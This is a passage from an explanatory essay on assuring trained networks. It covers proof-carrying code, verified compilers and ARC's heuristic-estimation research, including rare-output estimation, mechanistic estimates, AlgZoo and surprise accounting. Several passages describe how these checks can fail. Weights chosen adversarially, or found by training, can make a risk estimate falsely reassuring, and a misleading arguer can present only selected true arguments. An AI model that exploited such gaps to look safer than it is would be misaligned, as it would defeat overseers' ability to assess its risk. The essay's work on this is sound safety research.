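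A person can check every step of a proof without gaining this kind of understanding. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a difficult manuscript as a graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked it all. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, which he couldn't give.

*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a widespread view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for the real goal, human understanding. A proof that nobody understands is a poor proxy, so Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for good explanations as well as for proofs. With stronger verification, mathematicians who hold this view have less need to understand a proof before relying on the theorem, but they still want to understand it.

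### Programs that arrive with a proof

In 1997, long before AI could write proofs, George Necula described proof-carrying code, a method for using code from untrusted producers. The receiver, such as an operating system, publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may use only the memory set aside for it. The producer sends machine code with a proof. The receiver's software works out what must be true for the code to obey the policy and checks that the proof establishes it.

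The receiver doesn't have to know who wrote the code or whether anybody altered it on the way. If an alteration makes the code unsafe, no valid proof of its safety can exist, so the receiver rejects it. If the proof is still valid for the altered code, that code is safe too, though it may do something useless, since the policy covers only memory.

In Necula's scheme, the producer does the difficult work and usually has some idea why the code is safe. With an AI-written proof, neither the producer nor the recipient may understand why.

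Verified compilers apply the same principle to a whole class of programs. CompCert, by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, translates C programs into a form close to machine code. A machine-checked proof shows that the translated program behaves as the original allows, so users don't need a new proof for each program they translate. An unverified program handles one difficult step, choosing which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots, and a simpler, verified program checks each choice.

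In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs and found hundreds of bugs. The few they found in CompCert were in places its proof didn't cover.

### Which of the conditions hold for a trained network

These cases met three conditions that let checking replace understanding. The statement was exact, a small program that people had reason to trust could check the proof, and people could judge the proof separately from the system that wrote it, because a valid proof establishes its theorem even if that system was careless or hostile.

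Exact statements exist for some properties of trained networks, such as the aircraft advice, but not for honesty. A theorem about a network has to include the network itself, which for a large language model means billions of weights. A program can confirm that these match the weights in use, so people wouldn't have to read them, but they would have to read the definition of how the network computes, including how it rounds.

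A small trusted checker is the easiest condition to meet. Most network verifiers don't yet produce certificates, but this is mainly an engineering problem.

Whether people can judge a network's output without judging the network depends on the task. If the network writes proofs, or code that comes with a proof, people can check each proof and ignore the network. If it steers an aircraft, people need to verify the network's own behaviour, which requires a theorem about its weights. That theorem would be equally valid if nobody knew how the network had been trained. Most of what a chatbot produces, such as medical advice, comes with no certificate of correctness, so people who can't judge the advice themselves have to judge the chatbot.

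There also has to be a proof short enough to find and check. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. Mathematicians can leave the rest open, but a developer who needs a guarantee about a particular network can't choose an easier theorem. Retraining the network may make the proof easier. But if the small errors in a network cancel only by chance, as Gross and colleagues suspect they often do, there may be no short proof for even a better AI prover to find.

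AI provers have already contributed to work on trained networks, but on a small scale. For example, GPT-6 Astra proved results about state machines extracted from controllers. The extraction used sampled runs, which no proof assistant can turn into a theorem.

An AI prover could probably formalize in Lean the written arguments behind the compact proofs about models that find the largest number in a list, and this would be a natural next step. People would no longer have to trust those arguments because Lean would check them, but the guarantees would be no tighter.

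## Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that there may be no short proof that the small errors in a large network stay small. It still tries to turn an understanding of a network into assurance about how the network will behave, but with good estimates rather than worst-case proofs.

Suppose a network's output contains 300 errors of size 0.01 with unknown signs. In the worst case, they add up to 3. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be plus or minus, the typical total is √300 × 0.01, or about 0.17. If the right answer leads by 1 point, the errors could erase that lead in the worst case, but under the same assumptions about the signs, the chance of that is about 4 in a billion.

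This estimate can be wrong, because nobody has proved that the signs are independent. The lead disappears if 200 of the 300 errors count against it. Somebody who wanted the network to fail could choose weights that make this happen, and training might produce such weights by accident. In either case, the calculation would still give 4 in a billion. Weaker dependence between errors also occurs, as it did in one of the networks that find the largest number.

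ARC has estimated the accuracy of such a network. The calculation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming the worst about them, and it came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. People could tell the estimate was good because they can measure such a small network's accuracy directly, but for rare failures of a large model, they would have to trust the method.

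### Unrelated until someone finds a link

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. It consists of ordinary deduction plus one assumption. When people know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, they estimate

average of XY = (average of X) × (average of Y),

and they revise the estimate if somebody finds a link.

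One example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, about one number in 430 would start a pair, which would give 2.3 million pairs below a billion. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other links reduce that chance, and the combined effect is to raise the estimate by about a third, to 3.1 million. The true number is about 3.4 million.

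The same assumption can also fail completely. It predicts 2.3 million pairs of primes that differ by 1, but there is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

The absolute-value network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows how this works inside a neural network. Suppose x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we want the average of y². If a and b are the outputs of the two ReLUs, then

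y² = a² + b² + 2ab.

The averages of a² and b² are ½ each, and a and b each average about 0.40. If a and b are unrelated, ab averages 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, which makes the estimate for y² about 1.32. Someone may then notice that the two ReLUs receive opposite inputs, so at least one of them always outputs zero. The product ab is therefore always zero, and the estimate falls to 1, which is the true value.

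A proof checker gives no answer until it receives a valid proof, which then settles the question. Christiano and colleagues want a program that always returns a best guess and improves it as people supply more arguments. Such guesses are much easier to find than proofs, because a proof has to rule out every possible link, including those nobody has thought of.

### Outputs too rare to appear in tests

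ARC wants to estimate the probability of failures that testing is unlikely to reveal. A model that fails once in a billion requests will almost certainly pass a million tests, but it will fail regularly if a billion people use it every day.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs in three small language models with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Python tokens ending in a colon. For each model and kind of input, they chose 256 tokens that the model predicts with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities with more than four billion runs of the model, then gave each method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs to estimate them. With so few runs, random sampling would usually find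 no examples.

They tested two families of methods. One, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare token by sampling promising inputs more often, then corrects for the change. If an input comes up 10,000 times as often, each success with it counts as 1/10,000 of a success.

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random inputs, records the internal numbers just before the output step, and estimates how often such numbers would favour the rare token. It doesn't need to find a single input that produces the token. The better version splits each list of numbers into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 real runs into about four billion artificial ones.

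Both versions of importance sampling, which searches for failures, did better than both versions of activation extrapolation, which extrapolates from the model's internal numbers. The extrapolation version that splits those numbers still beat random sampling, but a simpler one based on a bell curve hardly did. The test was far from realistic, since each failure was a single token and each token of the input was drawn independently.

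Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods that don't search, for two reasons. First, a search can be hopeless. For example, SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, but treating the output bits as random gives an estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶ for the probability of that output. Second, training a model on the failures that a search finds is adversarial training, which developers already use.

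*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports problems with both families. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no example, so it returned zero. Presuming independence tended to make the estimates too high, because two uncorrelated parts can still be related, for example when both take extreme values on the same inputs.

### Estimates from the weights

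In 2025, ARC set itself a more concrete goal, which it explains in *Competing with sampling*. It wants to estimate a network's average output from the weights at least as accurately as random sampling could with the same amount of computation. If another program labels each output 1 for "catastrophic" or 0 for "not catastrophic", the average label is the probability of a catastrophe.

Suppose the label is 1 only when three conditions all hold, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Detecting a catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate their probabilities separately with about three million runs in total.

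ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they are made without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and the initial estimate of its average output is 0. If the network outputs 1 for 100 random inputs, sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate rises only to 100/1,024, or about 0.1, and stays there until somebody supplies a reason why the other inputs should also give 1. The estimate may be badly wrong until then, but good test results alone can't produce a favorable estimate.

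In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reached ARC's goal for some networks with random weights, which is how networks start before training. Without running the network, their program starts with the known distribution of the inputs and computes approximate statistics for each layer in turn. The simplest version mainly tracks the average value of each unit, while more detailed versions also track how pairs of units vary together, and then groups of three or four. The statistics for groups of three or four are zero if the values follow a bell curve, so in effect the program starts with a bell curve and adds corrections.

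Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, this method needs less computation than sampling if the network is wide enough. The theorem is about the average error over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular network. It also assumes polynomial units, while the experiments used ReLUs. With 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

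The method did especially well on rare events. In one test on networks with four hidden layers, it used about as much computation as running a network 5,695 times. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, its typical error was below 30%, whereas sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

These gains are in the number of arithmetic operations, but the program often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC hasn't optimised the code. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees apply only to random weights.

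Deep networks remain difficult even when their weights are random. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimation methods, starting with networks of eight hidden layers. ARC also allowed sampling, although it expected the best methods not to use it.

### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Trained networks are much harder, even tiny ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents a collection of them, each with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

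| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No method yet matches sampling |

The smallest network behaves like a handful of linear formulas, each applying to a different range of inputs. ARC's researchers checked the formulas one by one. In two of the ranges, the network compares the two numbers using weights that differ by about one part in 2,000. This mismatch implies an error rate of about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The researchers also understood the network well enough to write down weights with which it makes no mistakes.

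The number of formulas grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this method is impractical for the network with 432 parameters. The researchers therefore tried to reverse engineer its units. They found one that stores roughly the largest number so far, ignoring the latest entry, and others that store the largest number when a different entry is left out. Inspired by these units, they built a 22-unit network by hand that is 99% accurate.

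But they could explain only 5 of the trained network's 16 units and couldn't use this knowledge to estimate the network's accuracy well. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if an estimate matched sampling. People can therefore learn a lot about how a network works and still be unable to use that knowledge to produce a guarantee, or even a competitive estimate.

Verifiers can handle the aircraft networks, which have about 30 times as many parameters, so size isn't the only obstacle. Verifiers check limited ranges of inputs, whereas the accuracy here is an average over all lists of ten numbers.

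### What is missing for real models

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. Training creates links between units that the presumption of independence leaves out, and the estimates will be wrong unless a program can find and account for these links.

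In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher gives his personal view of what the plan still needs. He admits that when it comes to finding structure in trained networks, ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand." He thinks the search for structure has to happen during training. Most cryptographers believe that people can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Studying a finished network would be hopeless if its weights were scrambled this way, so ARC's method might not help an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights.

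The estimates also need a description of the inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues drew theirs from a bell curve, but nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. Researchers would have to infer a description from samples. The ARC researcher considers this acceptable because the outside world, unlike a network's weights, hasn't been optimised to look good to people. Somebody also has to define a good or catastrophic outcome mathematically, which is the same specification problem that verifiers face. He calls this the most neglected part of the plan.

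There are reasons to doubt that ARC will solve these problems soon. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an early account of the plan, named finding explanations as the main technical risk. It predicted significant progress within six months on formalising heuristic arguments and on checking whether a behaviour has the cause that an explanation gives. By 2026, heuristic arguments still had no accepted formal definition, and the ARC researcher wrote that nobody had even turned the checking step into a precise conjecture. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is a series of posts by a theorist who worked at ARC for a little over a year and became sceptical of its plan.

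Another difficulty is deciding what an explanation of limited size should cover. The mechanism behind a rare disaster may contribute almost nothing to a network's everyday performance, so a program that looks for the most useful explanation of that performance could leave the mechanism out.

### No agreed standard for a good argument

Mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid proof, but not on what counts as a valid heuristic argument. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate for X + Y should equal its estimate for X plus its estimate for Y, and repeating an argument shouldn't change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six. ARC also has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

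Even a good estimator could become less accurate after receiving a true argument. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the initial estimate of their sum is 0. If somebody proves that A is 1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the initial estimate was closer. Somebody who wants to mislead people can present only arguments that push the estimate in the wrong direction. With the 300 errors, they could reveal only those that help the right answer. A valid proof can't mislead people about its theorem in this way, no matter who supplies it.

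ARC has proposed a way to grade explanations, called surprise accounting. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all coming up heads, which is 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate adds 1 bit, because it could have been an AND gate, but it also makes "true" more likely, so the total falls to about 107 bits. A better explanation is that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the other half, so one of them must be true. Checking the gates that make this happen adds 23 bits and leaves nothing else surprising, so the total is 23 bits.

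These totals depend on which circuits people consider typical. If each gate could have been any of 16 kinds instead of two, noticing that one was an OR gate would add 4 bits to the total. There is no agreed way to make this choice, and it would be even harder to make when the system being explained is a language model.

### Explanations that only a program can use

*Competing with sampling* describes ARC's explanations as formal objects that could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. A program, rather than a person, would take the explanation as input and calculate the estimate. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but says it may not be "interpretability".

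Such an explanation would help people check a network without making it transparent to them. They might learn that the network has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, but not how the catastrophe would happen. They also couldn't browse the explanation for something that suggests a new question, which Filan considers a main use of transparency. They could use the same explanation to estimate many quantities, but would have to think of each one themselves.

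Lean proofs can be unreadable too, but the kernel checks every step. ARC doesn't require its estimator to check that an explanation is true. It relies on the program that builds the explanation during training, and hopes to prove that the resulting estimates are accurate on average over the random choices made in training. People would have to trust that program and the assumptions behind it. If either were wrong, a false explanation could produce a reassuring estimate, and nobody could find the mistake by reading the explanation.

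The danger is greatest if developers train a network to lower its estimated risk, as ARC proposes. Training could make the network safer, but it could also find weights for which the estimate is too low. ARC hopes to prevent this by updating the explanation during training to include everything the network learns, but it hasn't yet shown that this works.
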